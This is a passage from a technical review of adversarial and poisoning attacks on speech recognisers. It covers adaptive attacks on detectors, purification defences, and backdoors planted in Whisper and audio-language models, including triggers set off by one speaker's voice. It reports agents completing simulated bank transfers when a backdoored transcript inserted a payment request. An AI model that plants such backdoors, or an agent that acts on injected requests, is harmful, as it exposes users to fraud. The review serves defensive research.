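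Yang and colleagues tried to evade their own detector. Altering only the first half of the recording worked in 2% of attempts, and joining two separately altered halves never worked. A third attack optimised the whole recording and its first half together. This lowered the detector's score to 61%, but only if the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording. When the detector chose the cut at random, it scored between 79% and 89%, and they concluded that it resisted adaptive attacks.

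Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected a mistake in these tests. The attacks had no limit on loudness, and an attacker who can add any amount of noise should always succeed eventually. They therefore wrote their own version of the third attack, which minimises

ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*) + ℓ((*x* + *δ*)_pre, *y*_pre)

The first term is the loss for the target sentence *y* on the whole recording. The second is the loss for the start of that sentence on the start of the recording. To handle random cuts, the attack was made to succeed for cuts at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the recording at once, and it then also worked for cuts in between.

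The new attack produced the target sentence and evaded the detector every time. The perturbation's median peak was 46 on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for an attack on the undefended recogniser, a difference of only about 1 dB.

### Why beating old attacks proves little

Almost any disturbance can break an adversarial example made without a defence in mind, so a weak defence can score as well as a strong one when tested on such examples. Attackers who know the defence can include it in the loss and search for a new example, as they did with noise and MP3 compression.

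A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack may be poor. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, twelve of them for image classifiers, and got past all of them. Nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. In some cases the original attack had stopped too early, or its loss function didn't measure success properly.

One of these defences combined three image classifiers that ran at different numerical precisions. A simple attack on their average output cut the accuracy to 1.5%. That result is a reason for caution about *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), which proposes protecting speech recognisers by varying their precision.

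When a defence is tested, an attack with no loudness limit should succeed every time, and an attacker who knows the defence should do much better than one who doesn't. If neither is true, the test has probably failed to measure the defence's strength.

### Transcribing the sound twice

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, compare the transcript of a recording with the transcript of a slightly changed copy. Ordinary speech should survive the change, while the attacker's sentence should fall apart. The difference between the two transcripts is

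*d* = (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer transcript)

and the detector flags the recording if *d* exceeds a threshold.

Lingvo transcribed one altered recording as "hey google". After the change, it returned what the speaker had said, "this is no place for you". Turning the first text into the second takes 19 edits, and the longer text has 24 characters, so *d* was 19/24, or 0.79. An ordinary recording of "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" gave the same transcript before and after the change, so *d* was 0. Any threshold between these values separates the two recordings.

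In other cases, the transcripts before and after the alteration are more alike. One example that the researchers had optimised to work in many simulated rooms produced "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After they rounded off its samples, it produced "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The two transcripts differ by 6 edits in 43 characters, or 0.14, so a detector with a threshold of 0.2 would miss this example.

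Hussain and colleagues tested five ways of changing the sound:

- lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it
- rounding each sample to 6 bits
- weakening the lowest and highest frequencies
- reducing the recording to mel-frequency features and rebuilding the sound from them
- linear predictive coding, which describes each short window with a simple model of the vocal tract and rebuilds the speech from that

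For the adaptive attack, they searched for a perturbation that made DeepSpeech return the target both before and after the change *g*:

minimise ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*) + ℓ(*g*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), while |*δ*| ≤ *ε*

Whenever the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit *ε* by a fifth. The table shows the detector's accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's original attack, and the average loudness of the perturbation at which the adaptive attack reduced that accuracy to chance. Without a defence, the attack needed a perturbation at −45 dB.

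| Change to the sound | Accuracy against the original attack | Perturbation that defeats the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker low and high frequencies | 99.5% | −44 dB |
| Rounding | 98.5% | −37 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | −33 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | −17 dB |
| Mel-frequency features | 100% | −15 dB |

The five detectors performed almost equally well against attackers who didn't know about them. When the attacker did know, filtering the frequencies made the perturbation only about 1 dB louder, while rebuilding the sound from mel-frequency features made it 30 dB louder, or about 30 times the amplitude. A perturbation survives that rebuilding only if it changes the features. With the perturbation at −29 dB, the mel-frequency detector still classified 95.5% of recordings correctly.

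The figures of −17 and −15 dB depend on how good the adaptive attack was. The shortcut that worked for MP3, treating the change to the audio as though it had done nothing, failed against both of the stronger detectors, so the researchers had to program versions of them that worked with gradient descent. If they had stopped at the shortcut, both detectors would have looked unbreakable. A better attack might need less noise than theirs did.

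Against the original targeted attacks, the detectors could catch nearly every adversarial example without flagging any normal recordings. But the test used only 100 normal recordings, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Detection also requires running the recogniser twice, though both runs can happen at once.

*Dompteur* describes another defence, which compares the transcripts of several different recognisers. The defence relies on audio that fools one recogniser failing to fool the others, which is less certain when the recognisers learn in similar ways.

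### Forcing the attack to be audible

*Dompteur* proposes a defence meant to ensure that people can hear the attacks that still succeed. Perturbations hidden by masking work because a recogniser uses sounds that people can't hear. The defence removes those sounds and retrains the recogniser on the remaining audio.

If *S*(*t*, *k*) is the recording's level at time *t* and frequency *k*, and *H*(*t*, *k*) is the masking threshold there, the filter keeps that part of the sound only if

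*S*(*t*, *k*) > *H*(*t*, *k*) + *m*

The first filter removes only what a listener should be unable to hear when its margin *m* is zero. With a larger margin, it also removes some faint but audible sound. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz.

The researchers applied this to Kaldi. On ordinary speech, the original system had a word error rate of 5.90%, while the retrained one had 6.10% with no margin and 7.83% with a margin of 14 dB. The original system's error rate rose to 8.74% on filtered speech, which suggests that it had been relying partly on inaudible sound.

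In the adaptive attack, the attacker knew both filters and tried to make the speech recognizer transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". The researchers repeated the search with four step sizes and kept the quietest successful alteration for each recording.

| Margin | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original Kaldi, perturbation hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
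| 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| 14 dB | 0 of 50 | None succeeded |

With no margin, the defence stopped none of the attacks and made the perturbation about 5 dB louder. The paper's main figure, a 24.33 dB increase, comes from the 12 dB margin, where only two attacks worked. At that level the perturbation has roughly 36 times the power of the speech.

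The result of 0 out of 50 may partly reflect a weak search. The attack calculates slopes only for sounds that the filter currently lets through, so it cannot detect that a faint sound would pass if it were louder. The researchers say that other recordings or new attack methods might succeed.

In an online test, 355 people rated the sound quality of altered recordings next to the originals. The listeners clearly heard the difference, and rated the examples made against *Dompteur* lower than those made against ordinary Kaldi. A victim at home would have no original for comparison. This defence also gives no protection when the attacker doesn't need to hide, for instance when nobody is home.

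### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, the developer adds altered recordings with their correct transcripts to the training data, so the model learns to ignore the perturbations. Because the model changes during training, the developer has to keep making new attacks against it.

Olivier and Raj (2021) point out in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that adversarial training takes a lot of computation for speech. If each attack took three minutes, making one adversarial example for each of 100,000 recordings would take one graphics card about seven months. Developers can train with a fast single-step attack instead, but this protects the model much less.

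Adversarial training is more practical for a small classifier that recognises single words. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, tested it on spoken digits. The adversarially trained classifier got every unaltered digit right. Under the type of attack used in its training, which limited the perturbation's peak, it identified 71% correctly, compared with 1% for an undefended classifier. Its accuracy fell to 65% under an attack it had not been trained on, which limited the perturbation's total energy instead.

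### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing hides a perturbation under much stronger random noise. The defender makes several copies of a recording, adds different noise to each, runs the model on all of them, and takes a vote on the outputs. Once the noise is strong enough, a normal recording and its altered version are nearly indistinguishable to the model.

A classifier with ten labels can use a simple majority vote, but a speech recogniser has far more possible outputs. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no sentence had a majority. They voted on words instead, using ROVER, an older program that lines up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. They used 16 copies because voting becomes slow with many more.

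Noise makes ordinary speech harder to transcribe. On audiobooks, the undefended DeepSpeech 2 recogniser had a word error rate of 9.7%. After extra training on noisy speech, the defended version had a rate of 9% with weaker noise and 12% with noise twice as strong. With noise-reduction software instead of the extra training, the rates were 14% and 26%.

The adaptive attack, which averaged its slopes over 16 noisy copies, still forced the recogniser to return most of the target sentence. For the retrained versions, the word error rate against the target was 6% to 8%. But the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27 dB without the defence to 14 dB with weaker noise and 8 dB with stronger noise. At 8 dB, the perturbation was about nine times as large as without the defence, and easy to hear.

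The paper's claim that its best defence resists every inaudible attack applies only to targeted attacks. An attacker who only wanted to cause errors could still do so with quiet changes to the audio. Under such an attack, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, the retrained recogniser with stronger noise got 34% of words wrong, compared with 63% for the undefended one.

### What the guarantee covers

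Smoothing can also provide a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change if the perturbation is small enough, whatever attack produced it. Olivier and Raj adapted this to sentences.

Suppose that a share *p* of the noisy copies, more than half, give transcripts within a chosen word error rate of some sentence *s*. Then more than half will still do so after an attacker adds any perturbation whose total size is below

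*R* = *σ* · *z*(*p*)

Here *σ* is the strength of the added noise, and total size is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. The value *z*(*p*) comes from the bell curve and is 1.28 when *p* is 90%.

The guarantee allows some wrong words. At a permitted error rate of 30%, "unlock the front door" and "unlock the back door" would count as the same sentence. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that *s* is what the person said.

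The size limit is also small. A three-second recording has 48,000 samples, so the added noise has a total size of about *σ* × √48,000, or 219*σ*. With *p* at 90%, the guarantee covers perturbations up to 1.28*σ*, which is about 45 dB quieter than the noise. The weaker noise was at least 10 dB below the speech for most recordings, so the guarantee would cover only perturbations at about −55 dB or below. The attack on the undefended recogniser used a perturbation at −27 dB.

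Olivier and Raj did not compute guarantees for real recordings because estimating *p* reliably takes tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence, which was too slow with a large recogniser. The protection they measured is much better than anything they could guarantee, but a stronger attack might reduce it.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing a little of the noise at a time. Wu and colleagues used one to clean recordings in a defence called AudioPure. It first mixes the recording *x* with random noise *z*:

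*x*′ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *z*

The value of *a* is slightly below 1, so most of the speech survives while the noise disrupts the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise in a few steps, usually three. Because the model was trained on ordinary speech, it tends to restore the speech and not the perturbation. The classifier does not need retraining.

On spoken digits, AudioPure reduced accuracy on normal recordings from 100% to 97%. Against the adaptive attack, which calculated gradients through the whole cleaning process, the classifier still got 84% right, compared with 71% for adversarial training. AudioPure also scored 84% when the attack limited the total energy of its changes to the audio. Simple filters and smoothing scored about 1% or less against the same attacks.

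Stronger perturbations need more cleaning, but more cleaning also damages the speech. When the perturbation's peak was eight times as high, accuracy was 53% after three cleaning steps and 69% after five, even though the attack used a shorter and weaker search. With ten steps, accuracy was only 67% against the original, smaller perturbation.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues could guarantee far fewer correct answers than they measured in the ordinary attack test, even with only ten possible answers. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each recording through a version of AudioPure that used much stronger noise. This let them guarantee a correct answer for 40% of recordings against perturbations of total size 0.25. In the ordinary attack test, with almost the same limit on size, 84% of answers were correct.

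Full sentences are harder to defend than digits, as the failed vote on whole transcripts showed. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a paper on transferring attacks to fine-tuned recognisers, cites a 2025 conference paper that applies diffusion models to speech recognition.

### Neural codecs on Whisper

Most of these results come from systems such as DeepSpeech and Kaldi. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan tested a defence on the base versions of Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0 in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026). They compressed each recording with a neural codec and rebuilt it before transcription, hoping the codec would keep the speech and remove the perturbation.

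The codec replaces each piece of sound with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. A second codebook encodes what the first missed, a third encodes what is still missing, and so on. A medium number of codebooks seemed to work best, because using few degrades the speech and using many preserves the perturbation.

The attack was designed only to cause errors, and at first it did not take the codec into account. It raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%, while random noise with the same peak limit left it at 5.21%. Among codecs compared at similar file sizes, Mimi worked best, reducing the error rate under attack to 8.94%. MP3 and Opus reduced it only to about 19%. On Wav2Vec 2.0, MP3 did more harm than the attack. The error rate was 17.51% with MP3, compared with 10.06% for altered recordings with no defence.

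Choosing the nearest entry works like rounding, so the attacker gets no useful slope. A standard adaptive attack treats the codec as though it had changed nothing, and this made the defence look stronger than it was. Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of one entry with a weighted average of all of them. For a piece of sound *r* and an entry *e*_j, the weight is proportional to

exp(−‖*r* − *e*_j‖² / *τ*)

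Nearby entries count most in the average, which changes smoothly with the sound. The attack lowers *τ* as the search continues, so the average moves closer to the single entry that the real codec would choose. This attack largely removed the advantage of a medium number of codebooks. The researchers did not tune it separately for each codec, so a determined attacker might do better.

Audio-language models may need different defences, since detectors that distort the sound and compare the outputs, much as WaveGuard does, did poorly against AudioHijack.

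### From files to rooms

All of these defences appear to have been tested on recordings supplied as files. Hussain and colleagues included attacks prepared for simulated rooms, and their detectors classified 95% to 100% of the recordings correctly. However, only 47% of those attacks had worked before the defence was applied.

In a real room, an attacker needs a louder perturbation to survive the echoes, so *Dompteur* suggests that a smaller margin, which does less damage to ordinary speech, might be enough. But defence is also harder there. A command from across a noisy kitchen is already difficult to transcribe, so a small change to the sound could alter the transcript and cause a false alarm. Extra noise or heavy filtering could also do more damage to such a command than it did to clean audiobooks or newspaper sentences.

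*Dompteur* has another weakness if the perturbation arrives by ultrasound. Its filter removes sounds that would be inaudible to people if they heard the recording, but the microphone turns the inaudible ultrasound into ordinary sound in that recording. The perturbation could therefore be loud enough to pass the filter even though people in the room hear nothing.

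## Attacks through the training data

Someone who can tamper with a speech recogniser's training data can make it mistranscribe an unaltered recording later. In *VENOMAVE*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) describe what they call the first poisoning attack on speech recognition. Earlier targeted poisoning attacks were mostly on image classifiers, where one wrong label is enough. To replace one spoken word with another, an attacker has to cause several errors in the right order.

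The VenoMave attack makes a recogniser mistranscribe one particular recording without altering that recording. In the paper's example, somebody says "three eight two" and the recogniser returns "three nine two". The attacker adds altered recordings to the training data, for instance by contributing to a public collection, but doesn't change any transcripts and has no access to the finished model. The victim then trains a hybrid recogniser from scratch on the whole collection.

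### One word as six small tasks

A hybrid recogniser represents a word as a series of hidden Markov states. In the example, "eight" has five states, "nine" has three, and the speaker's "eight" lasts six frames. The network would normally label these frames 8₁, 8₂, 8₃, 8₄, 8₄, 8₅. To produce "nine", it has to label the same six frames with the states of "nine" in order.

A state can repeat, so several sequences would work. The attacker picks one in which each state lasts about as long as it usually does when people say "nine". In the training data, 9₂ is three times as common as 9₁, so the attacker gives it more of the six frames.

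This leaves the attacker with six small poisoning tasks, such as making the network label the first frame 9₁ instead of 8₁. For that task, the attacker takes recordings of people saying "nine" and alters some of the 9₁ frames. The speech and the transcript are both still "nine", so a person checking the recording should find that they match.

The attacker needs more altered frames when the original state, such as 8₁, is common in the training data. Many unaltered examples of that state, some very similar to the target frame, train the network to predict the correct label, and the altered frames must outweigh them.

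### Surrounding the target frame

The attack depends on how the network assigns a state to each frame. All the layers except the last turn the frame into a list of numbers, called its features. The last layer computes a score for each state as a weighted sum of those features, and the state with the highest score is the network's prediction.

With scores of this kind, a frame whose features lie halfway between those of two other frames also has scores halfway between theirs. Suppose one altered frame scores 5 for 9₁ and 3 for 8₁, and another scores 4 and 2. The frame halfway between them scores 4.5 and 2.5, so the network must label it 9₁ too. The network also gives the label 9₁ to any frame whose features are a weighted average of the features of frames it labels 9₁.

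The attacker therefore alters the poison frames *p*₁ to *p*_P until the average of their features is as close as possible to the features of the target frame *x*:

minimise ‖Φ(*x*) − (1/*P*) Σ_i Φ(*p*_i)‖²

Here Φ stands for all the layers except the last. Training pushes the network to label the poison frames 9₁, their correct state. If it learns to, and their average matches the target, it will also label the target 9₁. In practice the match is only approximate, and the network may not learn every poison frame, so the attack can fail.

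### Why the surrogates have to be new each round

The attacker does not have the victim's network and so cannot compute its features. In VenoMave, the attacker instead trains several surrogate networks with different random starting values and minimises the average distance over all of them.

Most earlier poisoning attacks on image classifiers were easier because the victim downloaded a trained network, kept its feature extractor Φ fixed, and trained only the last layer, so the poison could not change the features. When the victim trains a recogniser from scratch, Φ depends on the random starting values and on the poison itself. A network trained on the altered frames may represent them differently from one trained without them, and the poison may no longer surround the target in feature space.

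In each round, the attacker trains new surrogate networks on the current poisoned data, adjusts the poison to suit them, and puts the new version back into the training data. After enough rounds, the poison should need little adjustment even for freshly trained surrogates. The victim's network is then likely to respond to the poison as the surrogates do.

Using several surrogates also helps, because poison made for one network may depend on its particular starting values. The attacks succeeded 43% of the time with one surrogate per round, 77% with two, and 87% with eight. Ten surrogates did no better than eight. An attack with eight surrogates took about seven rounds and a little over three hours on average.

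### What VenoMave achieved

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attack on TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digit sequences. They chose 30 recordings of single digits and a random wrong digit for each, and 26 of the 30 attacks succeeded. Accuracy on other recordings fell only from about 98.8% to 97.8%, a drop that a developer might not notice.

The paper reports that the attacks poisoned 0.17% of the training data on average. This figure counts only the altered sound, about 25 seconds out of more than four hours. Those 25 seconds were spread over roughly 388 of the 8,623 training recordings, so the attacker had to tamper with about one recording in 22. That is a large share for one contributor to a large public collection. With only about six seconds of altered sound, the success rate fell to 23%.

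The published procedure trains a test model after each round and stops as soon as that model makes the intended mistake, which could inflate the success rate. However, between 80% and 87% of the attacks still succeeded when the researchers tried the same poison on victim models with other network designs and training settings. The result was similar when the attacker had recordings from only half of the speakers and the victim model was trained on the other half.

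If the attacker wants to play the target recording to a device, the attack also has to work with the echoes of a room. The researchers simulated three rooms with different amounts of echo. Success ranged from 33% to 73% and was lowest in the largest room, which had the longest echoes. The echoes presumably move the features of the target frames away from those of the poison, which the researchers had not prepared for playback.

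They also tried to hide the alterations from anyone listening to the training data. When the changes could exceed the masking threshold by up to 30 dB, 13 of 30 attacks (43%) succeeded. When the limit was 20 dB, none did.

In a listening test, 23 people transcribed poisoned recordings from successful attacks. They wrote down the original words for 87% of the recordings made without masking and 85% of those made with it. Masking therefore halved the number of successful attacks without making the words any clearer. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that, to a listener, some of the poisoned recordings don't match their labels.

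People in the test usually recognised the words, but they may still have heard something odd. Within the altered frames, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged about 2 dB without masking, so the change had more than half the power of the speech. A careful reviewer might hear a short burst of noise, but a collection with thousands of amateur recordings probably already contains many such bursts.

The researchers repeated the attack on Speech Commands, a collection of single spoken words such as "yes", "left" and "stop". The paper's text gives a success rate of 80%, but its list of individual attempts shows 11 successes out of 15, or 73%. In the successful attempts, the recogniser transcribed "yes" as "go" and "one" as "down". An attempt to make it transcribe "up" as "off" failed.

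The vocabularies were tiny, with 11 words in TIDIGITS and 35 in Speech Commands. The main surrogate network had about 100,000 parameters, compared with 39 million in the smallest version of Whisper. The researchers also assumed that the victim would build the hidden Markov model with the same settings as the attacker. An end-to-end recogniser has no hidden Markov model, so it isn't clear how an attacker would divide a word into separate tasks.

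### Backdoors set off by an added sound

VenoMave's attacker has to start again for every new recording, whereas a backdoor works on any recording that contains the trigger. To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds the trigger to some training recordings and replaces their transcripts with the output the trigger should cause. These recordings have the wrong labels, unlike VenoMave's poison.

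In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), Koffas, Xu and colleagues used an inaudible 21 kHz tone as the trigger. Their models classified one-second recordings as one of 10 or 30 words, and poisoning less than 1% of the training data produced attack success rates of up to 100%. The attacker only had to contribute recordings and did not need to know the model's design. Longer tones worked better because they affected more frames, and an inaudible tone can last for the whole recording.

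The tone was less reliable in a room. Koffas and colleagues installed a poisoned model on a phone and played the tone through home-cinema loudspeakers. It set off the backdoor more than 80% of the time from up to a metre away, but only when nobody was talking. The device must also take more than 42,000 samples a second to record the tone, whereas most recognisers use 16,000. DolphinAttack avoided this limit because the microphone turned the attack's ultrasound into ordinary speech frequencies.

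Audible triggers don't have this problem. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026) used sounds from nature and daily life as triggers in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, and report almost 100% success after poisoning 5% of the training recordings. Such a backdoor can also go off by accident, which causes more disruption but could lead someone to discover it.

Full transcripts are a harder target than single words. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) attacked the smallest version of Whisper. In their scenario, a robotics laboratory wants a vehicle to obey spoken instructions and downloads recordings to adapt Whisper to its own vocabulary. The attacker has published these recordings and hidden a backdoor in some of them.

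The triggers were sounds that would not seem out of place: a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm and a hydraulic lift. Each stood for a phrase such as "shut down" or "move forward and stop". When 5% of the training recordings contained the trigger, playing it before or after ordinary speech produced the attacker's phrase about 90% of the time. The hydraulic lift on its own reached barely 60%, perhaps because it resembled the background noise in other training recordings. The word error rate on normal speech changed by less than half a percentage point.

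A program that removes everything except speech can block some of these triggers. In tests by Bartolini and colleagues, it almost eliminated the finger snap and hydraulic lift triggers. In the worst case, a car horn after a spoken sentence, it only reduced the attack's success rate from about 90% to 60%. Some settings also removed real speech, which raised the word error rate from 1% to as much as 9.5%.

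### Backdoors in audio-language models

Developers often take an audio encoder and a language model from different sources and join them with a small connecting network, so an attacker might poison only one part.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested a backdoor triggered by the click of a typewriter key. With 5% of the training recordings poisoned, the model replaced the transcript with "This is a malicious sentence" 99.2% of the time. One click was enough to make the model misjudge a speaker's emotion, but replacing the transcript required a click about once a second, because each click affects only the sound near it and the attack had to suppress every word the person said.

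They then kept one part of the model clean while training the others on the poisoned data. The backdoor still worked at least 91% of the time, whichever part they kept clean. It worked 95.9% of the time when only the audio encoder was trained on poisoned data, and never when only the language model was.

For developers who reuse parts of models, it matters more that a backdoor can survive in a reused encoder. Fortier and colleagues took an encoder from a poisoned model, left it unchanged, and trained the rest on clean data. The transcription backdoor disappeared, but one that made the model describe speakers as angry still worked 63.5% of the time. They argue that clean training directly contradicts a false transcript because the words of a recording are hardly ever in doubt, whereas emotion is more ambiguous, so "angry" remains a plausible answer.

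Other properties of the audio can act as triggers. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) reports an average success rate of 88.7% for noise-triggered backdoors in audio-language models. In all these attacks, someone or something must still add the trigger to the audio when the victim uses the model.

### One person's voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor activated by the natural voice of one chosen person, whatever that person says. The attacker doesn't need a loudspeaker near the victim or access to the recordings. A compromised model could correctly transcribe everyone else at a company and alter only the chief executive's words.

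Krčo and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning, in which a developer continues to train an existing model. This attacker could be a dishonest model provider, an employee, or somebody who has broken into the training system. VenoMave's attacker has much less control, adding files to somebody else's collection without being able to influence how the victim trains. VenoMave's 87% success rate and the speaker backdoor's rate of roughly 90% therefore measure quite different threats. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, note that research on audio poisoning lacks standard benchmarks and threat models, which makes such comparisons even harder.

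A speech recogniser should return the same text whoever is speaking, but it still retains information about the speaker's identity. Krčo and colleagues could distinguish the target speaker from other people with about 98% accuracy using only the activations inside Whisper's encoder. Their attack first trains the model to distinguish speakers, which makes this information more prominent. It then trains the model to give the attacker's chosen output for the target and correct transcripts for everyone else.

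The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The attack used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of speech generated by a voice-cloning program. The model was supposed to replace everything she said with "I am hacked". The researchers tested it on real recordings from sessions they had not used in training.

| Model | Success on Dench's speech | Standard deviation between runs | False alarms on other speakers |
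|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 14.3 points | 1.7% |
| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | 97.0% | 1.3 points | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 13.7 points | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 5.4 points | 3.8% |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. For Whisper-medium, the average was 90.2% with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, so the weakest run must have succeeded only about 74% of the time. The runs differed much more when the researchers limited the sound to telephone frequencies. The average fell to 53.2% with a standard deviation of 49 points, which is possible only if one of the three backdoors almost never worked. Moderate echoes and background noise had less effect, with averages above 80%.

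Dench was also an unusually good target. On Whisper-medium, the backdoor worked 49.9% of the time for Dev Patel, 53.2% for Naomi Watts, 61.5% for Ryan Gosling and 67.7% for Michael Sheen. The average success rate for these four was about 87% on Whisper-large and 62% on Parakeet, where the rate for Sheen was only 38%. On most of the audio-language models the average was about 20%, so Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's high figure in the table is not typical of that model.

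False alarms were more common among people who sounded like the target. When the target was Watts, Whisper-medium transcribed 10.9% of recordings from the most similar voices as the attacker's phrase.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The backdoor made Whisper-medium less accurate. Its word error rate rose from 3.5% to 4.2% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that the researchers had also used for fine-tuning. It rose from 12.5% to 16.2% on VoxPopuli, which contains speeches from the European Parliament, and from 6.7% to 13.2% on another collection, FLEURS. Parakeet's rate rose by less than 1.6 percentage points on all three.

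A developer who compared the tampered Whisper with the original on unfamiliar recordings would probably notice the difference, but might attribute it to clumsy fine-tuning. The tampering was more obvious in the audio-language models. On FLEURS, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B output "I am hacked" for about 26% of recordings and the 7B model for 19%, although Dench was not the speaker.

Krčo and colleagues also tried a less obvious output, in which the model transcribes the target accurately except for adding or removing a "not". This worked in 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible, but in only 12.6% when the model had not first learned to distinguish speakers. That first stage made little difference to the success of the fixed phrase, but models trained without it had more false alarms and a higher word error rate.

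The fixed phrase therefore doesn't seem to need specialised training. Somebody who could only contribute mislabelled recordings of one person might be able to plant a cruder version, but the experiment does not show this, because even in the simpler version the researchers chose how often the model trained on the target's recordings and what other data it trained on.

### Agents that paid

A false transcript can do more harm when an agent acts on it. In another test, the tampered recogniser kept what Dench had said and added a request to transfer $5,000. The researchers gave the transcript to agents in a closed test environment with a simulated bank and checked whether the transfer took place.

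Whisper-medium added the request to its transcripts of 93.2% of Dench's recordings, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B added it to 77.4%. The table shows how often the agents made the transfer when the request was in the transcript.

| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
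| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

With Whisper and Opus, this would mean that about three in four of Dench's recordings lead to a transfer. The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures: the request appears in 96.9% of transcripts, and transfers occur in up to 87.5% of cases. GPT-4o's result with Whisper varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 40.7 points.

The agents received the transcript as a message from their user. Zorz (2026) points out in *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* that, as far as the agents could tell, the person at the microphone had asked for the payment. An agent is supposed to follow its user's instructions, so this attack is harder for it to resist than a command hidden in a video or a web page. Anyone who read the transcript could see the added request, but could not tell from the text that the speaker's voice had caused it.

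A backdoor of this kind also doesn't have to work every time. Someone who talks to an assistant all day gives the backdoor many chances to work, and the attacker may need only one transfer.

### Disguising the voice

Defences against added triggers don't suit this attack. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), a recent example, disturbs each incoming recording to check for a trigger, then cleans the suspicious ones so that the recogniser can still transcribe them. A speaker-activated backdoor has no added sound to remove, and a filter that keeps only speech would keep the trigger.

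Krčo and colleagues instead tried to disguise the speaker with two anonymisation programs. One shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but preserves the person's rhythm and intonation. The other recognises the speech and regenerates it in a different voice. The researchers tested both programs on backdoors for Patel and Watts in Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Shifting the frequencies reduced the backdoors' success rate to between 3% and 13%, and generating a new voice reduced it to less than 1%.

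The defence failed when the attacker prepared for it by including disguised recordings of the target in the fine-tuning data. Success on disguised speech rose to between 74% and 99% when the disguise shifted the voice's frequencies, and to between 53% and 91% when it substituted a new voice. Some of these rates are higher than those for the undisguised voices. The models may have learned to respond partly to traces of the anonymisation program. If so, they might also react to other people who use it.

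### Retraining on clean audio

Retraining was more effective, at least for Whisper. Krčo and colleagues further trained the tampered models on clean recordings from VoxPopuli or VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, with and without the target's own voice. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked.

| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the target | VoxCeleb with the target |
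|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Whisper lost its backdoor even when the clean data did not include the target. A company that adapts the model to its own vocabulary might therefore remove the backdoor without knowing it was there. People who use a downloaded model unchanged are most at risk.

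Qwen's backdoor was harder to remove. VoxCeleb data without the target's voice nearly removed it for Patel, but left it working 30.2% of the time for Watts. Only clean data that included the target's voice removed it for both, and a developer who doesn't know whose voice is the trigger can't deliberately include that voice. Only two speakers were tested, so it is unclear why the backdoor persisted so much more for Watts than for Patel.

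The Whisper result may also depend on how the attacker made the backdoor. Krčo and colleagues leave its persistence under retraining to future work, so a backdoor designed to survive retraining might last longer. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026), from the same month, reports more durable backdoors in general speech models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. These backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning for speech recognition on ten hours of recordings.

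Fine-tuning on up to 100 hours of transcribed speech looked promising as a defence, but it took about 12.8 times as long as the ordinary fine-tuning. Needing so much data and computation removes much of the reason for starting with somebody else's model.

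## Why evasion and poisoning need different defences

Retraining on clean audio removed the speaker-activated backdoor from Whisper but would do little against a perturbation hidden in a song, because the attacker could make a new one for the retrained model. WaveGuard can detect many such perturbations by changing the sound slightly, but would probably miss the backdoor, which mostly survived added noise.

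### The two conditions

A recogniser's output depends on the sound *x*, which evasion changes, and on the parameters *θ* that training produced, which poisoning changes. To resist evasion, a finished model has to satisfy

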